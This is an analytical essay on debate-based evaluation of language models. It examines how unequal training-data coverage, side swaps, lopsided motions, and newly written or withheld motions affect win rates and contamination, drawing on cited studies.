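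A judge's ability to answer a question may not affect its verdict much if it is instructed to set the answer aside. Cao and Zhao told their judges to decide which side argued better, not which answer was correct. GPT-4o could answer 72% of the questions correctly on its own. But when the weak Mistral 7B defended the official answers against DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o declared Mistral the winner in only 10% of the debates, so it must often have voted for an answer it would have rejected when answering alone. This is reassuring if the debates are used to rank debaters, but worrying if they are meant to lead a judge to the truth.

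### Models against experienced human debaters

Belluzzo and colleagues provide some evidence on how a model trained on a large amount of text does against people. The model they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters on the raters' average performance scores.

The raters also scored 11 qualities of the debating from 0 to 100. The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. If it won by recalling better evidence than its opponents, that advantage didn't show up in the evidence scores, and the raters didn't find its cases stale.

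However, the originality scores are poor evidence about recitation. Raters can only compare an argument with what they have read, so a point copied from an obscure Kialo debate may seem fresh. A rater who sees only one debate also can't tell whether a model gives the same speech every time. The scores show that recitation, if there was any, didn't bother the audience. They don't measure how much of the 51.2% came from memory, and clear, confident delivery alone could have won some debates.

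Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, and newer models are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds about ten UK policy issues in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time, but the AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. The study measured changes in attitude rather than debate verdicts, and participants heard only one side.

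The experiment partly separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of having room to use it. The AI systems normally sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, and its lead over elite debaters who had practiced against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limited AI had the same knowledge as before, so that knowledge gave it no lead over well-prepared people unless it could also write more than they did.

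Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. The practiced debaters made about five, judging by the reported increase after their practice, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI. Recalled facts seem to help, but skilled people can make up for having fewer. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a model might gain as much from a half-remembered statistic as from a correct one.

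If this carries over to debates, a large memory should be more useful in long speeches than in strictly limited ones. It may also help more in formats that reward evidence. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, 2025) reports that expert coaches preferred the arguments, evidence and cases constructed by DeepDebater, an automatic system for policy debate. We can't tell from their preference whether the system reasoned well or had good evidence to draw on.

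### An experiment that would measure the effect

None of these studies changes what a debater has read about a motion while keeping everything else the same. To do that, a researcher could write 200 motions on subjects with little published material, such as the rules of an invented town, and prepare full cases for both sides with replies to the main objections. One copy of a model would train on the cases for half of the motions, and a second copy on the cases for the other half. The two copies would then debate each other on all 200.

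The experiment would measure how often the copy that had read the cases for a motion wins debates on that motion. If reading them makes no difference, that copy should win about 50% of the time. A 60% win rate would mean that reading the cases adds about 0.4 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Both copies get the same kind and amount of training, so any general improvement or damage to their debating should largely cancel out, which it did not in the comparison of trained and untrained Llama models.

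The experiment needs about 800 debates to detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability, or two from each side on each of the 200 motions. With 100 debates, the true rate would have to be about 64% for the same chance of detection. Debates on the same motion tend to go the same way, so adding motions would help more than repeating them.

Researchers could train further copies of the model on the wording of the motions alone, on paraphrased cases, or on cases for only one side, then compare the results to see which kind of exposure matters. They would also want to repeat the test on a larger model, since evidence suggests that larger models are more sensitive to contamination.

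The researcher could then use the finished transcripts to test judges without running new debates. The researcher would train two copies of a judge, one on each set of cases, and have both judge every transcript. Since the speeches are identical, a consistent difference between the verdicts on familiar and unfamiliar motions would come from what the judges had read in training. A judge familiar with a motion might be more generous, because it fills in missing steps, or stricter, because it spots omissions more easily. A panel of people could judge a sample of the same debates for comparison.

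Training on planted cases would still differ from ordinary exposure. A model that has just trained on a few hundred polished cases may remember them better than it remembers opinion columns scattered through trillions of words. To better match real conditions, researchers could mix the cases into a model's original training data, as *Hubble* did with its test passages, and vary the number of copies.

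## Unequal coverage of the two sides of a motion

A model may have read far more text on one side of a motion than on the other. If newspapers have printed a thousand columns calling for a ban on smartphones in schools and only fifty opposing one, a debater assigned to PRO probably has more arguments to draw on. A side swap removes much of this unfairness by giving each model a turn with the better-covered case, but some can remain. Researchers also learn little about two debaters from a motion on which PRO almost always wins.

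### How one side comes to have more text

People who want to change a rule probably write more about it than people who are content with it, so many motions may have more text on one side. Political camps also write about different subjects. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three families of open models. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared many subjects, such as climate protection and relations with China, but affordable housing was common mainly in left-leaning documents and gun laws mainly in right-leaning ones. A corpus that leans left overall could therefore still contain plenty of right-leaning text relevant to a motion on gun laws.

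Free text is easier to include in training data than text behind a paywall. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, point out that governments have long given away their own messages, while publishers of high-quality writing are making it harder to access. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text came from copies on other sites. Censorship widens the gap by removing replies to the state's messages.

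The better-covered side can also depend on the language of the debate. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that Turkish documents may more often support Turkey's position on the Aegean islands, and Greek documents Greece's. A model could then have more arguments for Turkey's side when debating in Turkish and for Greece's side when debating in Greek.

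### Measuring stance in training data

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, measured the stance of five open corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases. For a case about lethal injection, they searched Dolma, the training data of the OLMo models, for terms such as "capital punishment" and found 206 documents. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favor), and the researchers averaged the ratings. On a sample of 80 documents, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, so single ratings are rough. The averages were more reliable and did not shift significantly when the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the documents.

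A researcher could use the same method on a debate motion by replacing the court's decision with the motion. The average score alone would be misleading, though, because a hundred neutral documents and fifty passionate ones on each side could both average 3, and only the second set would help a debater much.

Ceron and colleagues counted the documents on each side instead. The table shows their counts for five of eight policy issues in a sample from an earlier version of Dolma.

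| Policy | Documents in favor | Documents against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 80% |
| Civil rights and equality for minorities | 4,219 | 1,137 | 79% |
| Tougher policing and criminal justice | 1,310 | 1,774 | 42% |
| Tighter limits on migration | 413 | 588 | 41% |
| Freer markets | 681 | 2,134 | 24% |

Across the six current datasets in the study, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. The highest ratio came from examples that developers use to teach an already trained model how to respond, but only about 2.6% of those examples had a political leaning.

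Ceron and colleagues checked the direction of the skew by counting documents from news outlets with a known leaning. In three datasets, 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. These figures are weaker evidence of a left-leaning skew than they seem, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) were left-leaning.

Both studies also asked models for their own opinions. Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's stances and those in its training data. Xu and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 between the opinions of two OLMo models and those in Dolma. They found no similarly strong link between most models' opinions and those of surveyed Americans.

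These correlations don't establish that a model got its opinions from the corpus it was trained on. Ceron and colleagues' figure is based on only eight policy issues, and the four pre-training corpora they studied agreed with one another at 0.96. A model's opinions would therefore correlate almost as well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. Xu and colleagues found a similar result with GPT-4o, whose training data is secret but whose answers correlated with Dolma.

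Neither study included debates. A model whose outputs favor one side of a motion may still argue the other side just as well, so a corpus's effect on opinions is at best weak evidence of its effect on win rates.

### Why counting arguments isn't enough

A debate can have equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments and still cover only one side of the motion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 40% to 60% of the arguments were supporting in the vast majority of the roughly 2,900 popular Kialo debates they collected. But they labeled each argument by whether it supported or attacked its parent in the tree, which is often another argument rather than the motion. Suppose ten arguments attack a motion directly and each has one supporting argument beneath it. Half of the 20 arguments count as supporting, yet all 20 oppose the motion. To find which side an argument is on, a researcher has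 to follow the path up to the motion and count the attacks along the way. The argument is PRO if that number is even and CON if it is odd.

Even a correct count of the arguments on Kialo would be a poor guide to the rest of a corpus. Kialo's moderators reject repeated arguments, so an argument that many people have made can appear just once, the same as an argument that only one person has made. On the open web, the popular argument would appear many times.

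Repetition makes a model more likely to memorize a point, but a debater can use the point only once. In a debate with three or four short speeches, a PRO debater with five good arguments for the smartphone ban may do as well as one with fifty. Having five rather than none matters much more. A side with little coverage may therefore be at no disadvantage if its few articles are thorough.

A model can also learn one side's arguments from articles that support the other. A columnist who favors the ban will usually mention the worried parents in order to answer them, so the model can learn both CON's best argument and the standard reply from the column, and the reply may help PRO more. Labeling the whole document "in favor" hides that it contains material for both sides.

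Waight and colleagues provide direct evidence that equal numbers of documents can have unequal effects. They further trained Llama 2 13B on state-scripted Chinese news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics from the same dates, or on random Chinese web pages. All three made the model's answers more favorable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer in almost 80% of comparisons with the original.

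More arguments for one side can even move a model toward the other. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) put arguments from the website ProCon into the instructions of nine models and then asked for their views. When Llama 3.1 8B was given only arguments against banning TikTok, its support for the ban rose by 12.2%, the opposite of what simply adding up the arguments would predict. This was the largest effect of its kind, and it came from arguments in the model's instructions, not ones remembered from training.

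A better measure of coverage would group a corpus's arguments into distinct points, as Kim and colleagues did with essays, and record how often each point appears, how strong people think it is, and whether the corpus also contains a good reply. Researchers would still need debates to find out how much these factors affect who wins.

### What a side swap cancels

A simple model shows which effects of coverage remain after a side swap. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Differences between Bradley-Terry ratings are on the same scale.

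Let s be a model's general debating skill and d the side advantage, which is positive if the motion favors PRO. Let m(PRO) be what a model gains from everything it has read when it argues PRO, and m(CON) the same for CON. When A argues PRO, the log-odds that it beats B are

L₁ = (s_A − s_B) + d + m_A(PRO) − m_B(CON)

After the swap, A argues CON, so the side advantage counts against it:

L₂ = (s_A − s_B) − d + m_A(CON) − m_B(PRO)

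Averaging the two gives

(L₁ + L₂)/2 = (s_A − s_B) + ½[m_A(PRO) + m_A(CON)] − ½[m_B(PRO) + m_B(CON)]

The side advantage d cancels out of the average. Each model's skew, the difference between its gains on the two sides, also cancels because the average depends only on the sum of the two gains. If A gains 1 as PRO and nothing as CON, the average is the same as if it had gained 0.5 on each side. The average still includes skill and half the difference between the two models' total gains.

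The table shows three cases in which the models have equal skill and the motion itself favors neither side.

| Gains from coverage | A's log-odds as PRO | A's log-odds as CON | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models gain 1 as PRO and 0 as CON | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A gains 1 as PRO only, B gains 1 as CON only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gains 1 as PRO only, B gains nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the top row, both models were trained on the same one-sided opinion columns. Swapping sides keeps the comparison between them fair, but the motion appears to favor PRO only because of their training data. In the middle row, the models were trained on opposite sides of the controversy, and neither the average nor the separate results show this. Only the bottom row produces a wrong ranking, with A appearing stronger because it was trained on more material.

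The ranking is therefore at risk when one model has gained more in total from its training data, whichever side that data supports. Choosing motions with equal numbers of published arguments on each side would not prevent this, because a model trained on many arguments for both sides of the smartphone debate would still have an advantage over one trained on none. If most models have similar skews, as the strong agreement between corpora suggests, the top row is probably more common than the bottom one. Gains that all the models share cancel out, as other shared contamination does.

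The model assumes that the effects are additive. In a real debate, knowing PRO's case may help more against an opponent that relies on it than against one that improvises. Swapping sides would then remove only part of the skew.

### What a lopsided motion costs

A fair motion can still be a poor test of which debater is better. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 in log-odds, and neither gains from coverage. On an even motion, A wins 62% of the time on either side. If the motion favors PRO by 3, A's log-odds are 3.5 as PRO and −2.5 as CON, so A wins about 97% of debates as PRO and 8% as CON.

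| Result | Even motion | Side advantage of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins as PRO | 62% | 97% |
| A wins as CON | 62% | 8% |
| A's average win rate | 62% | 52% |
| A wins both debates of a swap | 39% | 7% |
| B wins both debates of a swap | 14% | 3% |
| Each model wins one | 47% | 90% |

The gap in skill is the same in both columns, but on the lopsided motion, the average win rate alone makes the two models look nearly equal. Distinguishing them from equally skilled models would take about six times as many debates.

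Averaging the log-odds would recover the full 0.5, but a single pair of debates isn't enough to estimate them, since a model that has won its only debate on a side has infinite log-odds. Counting double wins avoids this problem. In both columns, A wins both debates about 2.7 times as often as B does, because the side advantage cancels in that ratio, and half the natural logarithm of 2.7 is 0.5. Moniri and colleagues' rule of counting only double wins is therefore a sound way to deal with side advantage, but it discards most of the debates on lopsided motions.

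Milder imbalances have a much smaller effect. With a side advantage of 1, PRO wins 73% of debates between equals, and A's average win rate is still 60%. Researchers have little reason to discard such a motion, but one that PRO wins 95% of the time between equals is hardly worth running.

Having the models swap sides doesn't help when researchers use debate to find the truth, because a false claim that the training data covers better than its refutation may keep winning whichever model defends it.

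### Other causes of a lopsided result

If PRO wins 80% of debates on the smartphone ban, PRO may have the better case. Merit is hard to separate from coverage, because people tend to write more in support of a strong case. Triedman and Shmatikov found that, before models were given any arguments, they gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. On 21 issues, including school book bans and whether golf is a sport, every model that took the full test was this one-sided. The models may agree because they were trained on the same one-sided text, or because they all identified the better answer.

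Speaking order can look like a side advantage if the same side always speaks last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) used debates from debate.org, where people argued in writing and other users voted. CON won 63% of the three-round debates, 55% of those with four rounds and 62% of those with five, probably because CON usually had the last word. GPT-3.5 also favored the last speaker when it judged these debates. It still leaned toward PRO after the researchers controlled for the order and labels of the two sides, so a judge may have a general preference for agreeing with motions.

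A judge may also have a stance on the motion itself. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, had five models debate questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. Their main evidence is that each judge's rate of ties changed little when other models did the debating. GPT-4o called a tie in 33% to 40% of debates and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8% to 11%. But a judge could call ties at a stable rate and still switch which side it favors in the other debates.

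The wording of the motion is another possible cause. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared questions that differed only in which political camp's term they used. Models' answers moved toward the camp whose term appeared in the question. A motion to "confiscate" pupils' phones might do worse than one to "store" them.

Researchers can test for each of these causes by changing one thing at a time:

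| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Speaking order | Let CON open half of the debates |
| The judge's opinions | Use judges that disagreed about the motion beforehand |
| Wording | Run a second version in the other camp's vocabulary |
| The debater's own leaning | Compare models with opposite views on the same side, against the same opponent |
| The merits of the motion | Compare with results from human debaters |

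### Arguing for and against one's own view

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined whether models argue better for what they believe. Some of them also worked on the 2026 experiment on human and model judges. The team collected 300 questions without a factual answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Every pair of models debated each of these from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

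All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own belief. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it preferred those that went against the model's belief. It found them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They also attacked the opponent more.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt that the comparison applies to AI. A simpler possible explanation is that the judge, Haiku, was instructed to say which stance was right, not only who had argued better. For example, one question is whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. A debater might argue elaborately for lying to the client, and a sensible judge would still reject that stance.

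The judge's decisions support this explanation. In debates where both models wrote at the same time, Haiku picked the same stance on a given question 84.5% of the time, whoever was defending it. The researchers attribute this largely to the judge's prior beliefs, but many of the questions have an answer that most people would accept. If all four debaters and the judge shared that answer, a debater arguing for its own belief usually had the easier side. The higher ratings may therefore reflect having the easier side more than any benefit from believing the argument.

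The finding on quality complicates the idea that coverage drives results. If models tend to believe what their training data supports, and that data also supplies better arguments, they should have argued more clearly and with better support for their own beliefs. But GPT-5 preferred their arguments against those beliefs. Either coverage matters less for moral dilemmas than for public policy, which seems likely, or a model's beliefs don't reliably indicate which side its training data covers more.

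A debater's leaning toward one side should have little effect on a ranking. If the leaning helps a model on one side as much as it hurts the model on the other, swapping sides cancels the effect.

### Checking a motion's balance

Human tournaments publish results by side, which makes them a useful comparison. On the effective altruism motion at Yale's tournament, each side's average was 0.03 points from an even 1.5. If the four teams in a debate are equally likely to finish in any order, chance typically moves a side's average over 30 debates by about 0.12 points, so the Yale result was well within the range expected of a balanced motion. Chance would have been an unlikely explanation only if the averages had reached about 1.73 and 1.27.

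Thirty debates can reveal only a fairly large imbalance, and the results apply to people with 15 minutes to prepare. That time limit makes the results useful to compare with those from models. If a motion is balanced among students without internet access but PRO wins 85% of the time among models, the motion's merits alone probably don't explain the gap. Unequal coverage, the model judge and the models' own leanings could all contribute. If PRO wins easily in both settings, the motion itself is a more likely cause.

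Another check uses people's opinions. Where Radharapu and colleagues had enough human answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of respondents chose the same answer. This rules out motions that nearly everyone agrees on, but people can be evenly divided on a motion that is much easier to argue from one side. For example, a tax cut may have a simple case in favor and a technical case against.

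The most direct check is to have a model debate a copy of itself. Skill cancels because both debaters have the same amount, leaving

log-odds that PRO wins = d + m(PRO) − m(CON)

If PRO wins about half of these debates, the motion is balanced for that model, whatever the reason. Running 50 such debates on every candidate motion would identify those with a side advantage of 3, where PRO would win about 48 of the 50. The debates wouldn't show whether a lopsided result came from the motion itself or from the model's training data.

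### Estimating the effect of coverage

The side advantage d is the same for two models if the judge and format are the same, so subtracting one model's log-odds on this check from the other's removes d and leaves the difference between their skews. Suppose PRO wins 73% of the debates when model A argues with itself and 62% when model B does. The log-odds are 1.0 and 0.5, so A's skew toward PRO is greater by 0.5. With 200 debates per model, chance would typically move this difference by about 0.2.

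A researcher could take two models with open training data, measure how well each corpus covers the two sides, and check whether the model with more PRO material also skews more toward PRO. The test would need many motions, because training corpora are so similar that the differences in coverage will be small on most of them. The models' own leanings also affect the difference in skew, and these may come from other sources, such as later training on human preferences.

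Comparing two versions of a model with different training cutoffs gives a larger contrast in coverage. For example, most of the columns in favor of school phone bans might have appeared between the two cutoffs. If the log-odds for PRO rose from 0.4 to 1.1 on that motion, and from 0.2 to 0.3 on a motion whose coverage had stayed the same, the extra coverage might account for the 0.6 difference between the two increases. Subtracting the second increase allows for a general shift toward PRO in the newer version, but not for new evidence. If the columns appeared after good studies of phone bans, PRO's case may have improved along with its coverage.

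Running the debates in two languages avoids the need for a second model. Waight and colleagues report on their project's website that, in a blind comparison, people found commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions more favorable in Chinese than in English 75.3% of the time. A researcher could run a motion on the Aegean islands in Turkish and in Greek, translate all the speeches into English, and give them to the same judge. Because the model may debate better in one language, it should again debate against itself.

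All of these comparisons are observational, so something other than coverage could explain the result. Extra training on documents chosen by the researcher gives firmer evidence, and Waight and colleagues' three sets of documents are a good template. For the smartphone motion, one copy of a model would train on columns in favor of the ban, another on neutral reporting about phones from the same months, and a third on random web pages. Each copy would then debate itself. If PRO's win rate rose only in the first copy, the cause would be one-sided argument rather than familiarity with the subject.

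## Newly written and withheld motions

Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers can rarely measure what it contains about a motion. They can instead choose motions that the data is unlikely to cover, either new ones written after the model's training cutoff or withheld ones that web crawlers can't collect because they are unpublished.

Models may later train on a newly written motion, and a withheld motion may cover a topic whose arguments they have already read. For example, a motion about a court ruling from last month is new to today's models, but if a researcher publishes it with the results, next year's models may have read it, along with what columnists wrote about the ruling. If a researcher wrote a motion in 2023 to ban smartphones in schools and never showed it to anyone, the motion is withheld, but current models have almost certainly read the arguments about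 such a ban.

### Secrecy in debating tournaments

University debating depends on keeping motions secret until minutes before a round. According to the WUDC manual, a group of senior judges called the Adjudication Core sets the motions and announces each one to all teams 15 minutes before the debates begin. Debaters who don't know a word in the motion may ask the Core to define it, but may not ask for any other help.

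WSDC, which runs the world championships for schools, has published more detailed instructions for impromptu rounds. Volunteers hand out sealed envelopes, debaters give their electronic devices to their coaches, and everyone who isn't debating moves to another floor before the organizers release the motion. If a team asks for a clarification, its opponents receive the answer too.

These rules stop teams from preparing a case with a coach or a search engine. They don't affect what debaters already know, and the manual suggests that some well-established motions are worth reusing. Its advice to Adjudication Cores also mentions "new formulations of old motion ideas." A short preparation time still limits people, because they can remember only a little of what has been written on most topics. It doesn't limit a language model in the same way, because the model was trained on such writing long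 before the motions were sealed.

Tournament motions also stop being secret when the round begins. They soon appear on public lists, and some of the debates appear on YouTube, where Tiwari and colleagues found theirs. If a researcher borrows a motion the day after a tournament, its wording is new to existing models, but only until developers train the next ones.

### How to write a new motion

A new motion needs a recent or invented conflict in which both sides have good reasons. Suppose a fishing town has one crane, which can lift only 40 of the town's 60 boats out of the harbor before a storm, so the harbor office draws lots for places. The motion is "This house would let boat owners sell their places in the crane queue."

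Both debaters then need the same facts. Most of the motions in Tiwari and colleagues' collection came with an "info slide" explaining key terms, and a test for models can use a longer one. For the crane motion, it might explain that one in ten boats left in the water sinks, that small boats sink more often than large ones, and that a sunken boat can block the harbor for weeks. It shouldn't include arguments. For example, a line about poor fishermen feeling pressure to sell would give CON a point that it should have to come up with itself.

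Supplying facts is especially important for recent events, because a model may do badly on them just because it doesn't know what happened. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models' scores on a full set of medical cases with their scores on cases published after their training cutoffs. On the later cases, 32 of the models did worse, though the largest drop was only about 4%. The paper attributes the drops to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. In a debate, an info slide removes much of the effect of outdated knowledge.

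The researcher should next search for close paraphrases of the motion, then for the same conflict in other settings. For the crane motion, these might include the sale of airport landing slots or of places in line for concert tickets. Finding such a debate doesn't disqualify the motion, but it shows which arguments a model could reuse. Searching for short fragments is safer than typing in the whole motion, which would reveal it to the search company.

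Human debaters should then argue the motion from both sides to test its balance, using the checklist in the WUDC manual. Under that checklist, both sides should be able to win, whether the debaters are novices or experts, and each side should find it about equally easy to answer the other's best argument. Neither side's case should depend on an insight that many teams will miss. If CON loses every crane debate in which it fails to mention the blocked harbor, the info slide should make that fact more prominent. The checklist also advises against motions with an obviously better compromise. CON could propose buying a second crane, for example, so the slide should include the fact that the town can't afford one.

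The researcher should record when they wrote the motion, when any real events behind it happened, and when a model first received it. A margin of several months after the training cutoff is sensible, because published cutoffs are approximate. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) looked for a fall in a DeepSeek model's scores on programming problems released after its July 2024 cutoff. The clearest breaks were at April and May 2024, which were included only as a check. The study suggests that solutions to that spring's contests had reached the training data gradually, but doesn't claim to have detected contamination.

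The last step is to restrict access to the motions. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on obscure programming languages, is a good template. It gives its private problems only to evaluators who agree not to redistribute them. Its leaderboard shows each model's overall accuracy but not which private problems the model solved, so that nobody can use the results to train a model on particular problems. A debate test could similarly publish ratings without transcripts or results for individual motions. Anyone who tests a motion's balance would also have to keep the motion secret.

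### Four kinds of unfamiliar motion

The crane motion relies on an invented institution. Researchers can also base motions on recent events, change a familiar motion, or have a model write new ones.

| Kind of motion | Example | What a model may already know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff | Whether to reverse last month's ruling on searching pupils' phones | Older arguments about privacy in schools | Later models will have read about the ruling |
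| Invented institution | Selling places in the crane queue | Arguments about markets and fairness | Debaters have to absorb many new facts |
| Altered familiar motion | A school phone ban that gives every pupil a basic phone | Most of the case for and against phone bans | The change may favor one side |
| Machine-written | A motion that a model produces on request | Possibly the whole controversy | The model may choose well-worn topics |

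Altered motions can help detect recitation, but as a protection they work only if the alteration is substantial. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating exam questions to reduce contamination. They took ten models that had passed three contamination checks, trained them on the original questions from five exams, and then measured two properties of each update:

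Fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

Resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M*, D′))

D is the original exam and D′ is the updated one. M is the clean model, and M* is the same model after training on D. R lists which questions a model gets right, and H is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. Fidelity is therefore high if the updated exam tests the same things as the original, and resistance is high if training on the old questions doesn't change the results on the new ones.

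These are the averages for MMLU after a mild dose of training on the original questions:

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Combine six kinds of rewriting | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| Write a new question testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference. New questions gave much better protection against contamination but tested something else. No method that kept a question's meaning was significantly more resistant than the original questions on every one of the five exams. Heavy rewriting also introduced mistakes. One rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" specified the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

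A motion has no official answer that a change could make wrong, so low fidelity matters less in a debate, unless the researcher wants to compare the old and new versions. But the high resistance in the last row means only that training on the old questions helped little with the new ones. A model could still have learned the answers to both from a textbook, just as it could have learned arguments about an altered phone ban from newspapers.

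A model can write new motions cheaply, but it may also compete in the debates. Zhao and colleagues, whose Auto-Arena system uses a model to write its questions, tested whether writing the questions gives a model an advantage. GPT-4 won 80% of its debates with Claude 3 Haiku on mathematics questions that GPT-4 had written, and 77% on questions that Haiku had written. Each set had only 30 questions, so the test could have missed an advantage of 20 points. The choice of topic is a bigger worry for debate motions. Kim and colleagues found that different models converge on the same few arguments, and models may well converge on the same few motions too.

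Machine-written questions also make contamination harder to see. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers that appeared after their training cutoffs, the opposite of what contamination would cause. The researchers then blanked out words in papers' abstracts and asked six models to fill them in. All six did worse on the later papers, by 0.7 to 5.3 points when another model graded the answers.

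The most likely explanation is that the models had read many of the older papers, but that this helped only when the question kept the original wording. Equal scores on old and new questions therefore don't show that a model hasn't read the sources. In debates, arguments from old controversies also often work on new events, so a model may do equally well on old and new motions because it is reciting memorized arguments on both.

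### What a search for the wording misses

Zhao and colleagues searched the web for Auto-Arena's questions and found exact text from only 2% of them. This search establishes little about contamination, because it compared each question only with the short snippets from the top ten results and could have missed a match in the full text of a page.

Even a perfect search for a motion's exact text would not show whether a debater had already seen arguments on the topic. In one Auto-Arena question, the model must analyze "the social and economic consequences of the one-child policy in China." The question's exact wording may appear nowhere online, but people have written about the subject for decades. If a researcher turned the question into a motion condemning the policy, a debater could draw on that writing.

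Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often text searches miss a known match. They collected pairs of programming tasks in which a training example was equivalent to a test question but used different words. Zhao and colleagues' rule, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the pairs for one test and 0.3% for another. Seven methods together, including the filters two developers used on their own training data, caught no more than 11%.

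Searching by meaning works better, but the search has to check many matches. On a test made from programming contests, only 28% of the questions had an equivalent as their single closest match in the training data. When the researchers checked the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets, they found an equivalent for 76% of the questions. A search that stops after ten results could easily miss a newspaper debate about selling places in a queue.

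These hidden equivalents affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples were equivalent to a given question on one programming test. They then trained models on equivalents of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, at the same rate. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher for these models than for models trained without the equivalents. The gains mostly didn't extend to other tests.

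Hiding part of a motion set may not fully protect that part from contamination, because a model that trains on material about the public motions may also improve on the hidden ones. Nobody has tested this with debates. Until someone does, the hidden motions should differ from the public ones in style and structure as well as subject.

The main limit on both protections is that newly worded motions can still invite familiar arguments. On the crane motion, PRO can say that a voluntary sale leaves both parties better off, and CON can reply that rich owners will outbid poor ones. Both points are familiar from debates about selling kidneys. Most new motions will probably invite familiar arguments too, since Bilu and colleagues' argument classes fit 85% of later motions. A model is still unlikely to have read a finished speech about the crane or a prepared answer to the point about blocked harbors.

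### Private and refreshed tests

Other kinds of tests already use both newly written and withheld questions. LiveBench, a general test of language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, so the whole set changes roughly every six months, according to *Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers support claims of record scores. The new questions draw on recent mathematics contests, news articles and research papers.

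A set of 300 motions on the same schedule would need 50 new ones a month, each with an info slide and trial debates. Sun and colleagues cite an exam of 448 expert-written questions that cost over $120,000 to produce, or about $270 per question. At that price, 50 motions would cost more than $13,000 a month.

*EsoLang-Bench* has a slower schedule that may suit debates better. It has 80 public problems, and its maintainers plan to add at least 40 private ones every six months, all written after the refresh date. Each time, they will retest every listed model on the public and private problems together. Retesting old models is important for debates too, since a new model's rating on new motions isn't comparable with an old model's rating on old ones.

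The effect of refreshing a test is easiest to measure when the new questions differ from the old ones only in date. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) applied the same sampling rules to school exams from around June 2025 and from March 2026, keeping the mix of subjects and question types the same. It describes refreshing as a way to reduce contamination, not eliminate it. Debate researchers could copy the design by matching each month's motions on type and subject area. If one month had more policy motions and the next had more value motions, win rates could change for reasons unrelated to exposure.

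Another proposal would make secrecy unnecessary. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls on researchers to publish tests in a form that people can use for evaluation but models can't learn from. For a debate test, this could protect the motions and info slides, but not the arguments, which other people publish in ordinary text.

### What secrecy costs

When researchers keep motions secret, outsiders can't check them for loaded wording or info slides that favor one side, and other researchers can't repeat the debates. The same trade-off applies to *M-GATE* (2026), a translation test that keeps its test set private and releases only illustrative examples. A trusted third party could hold the motions, run the debates and check the wording for bias. Researchers could also publish each motion after retiring it, so that critics could examine old results.

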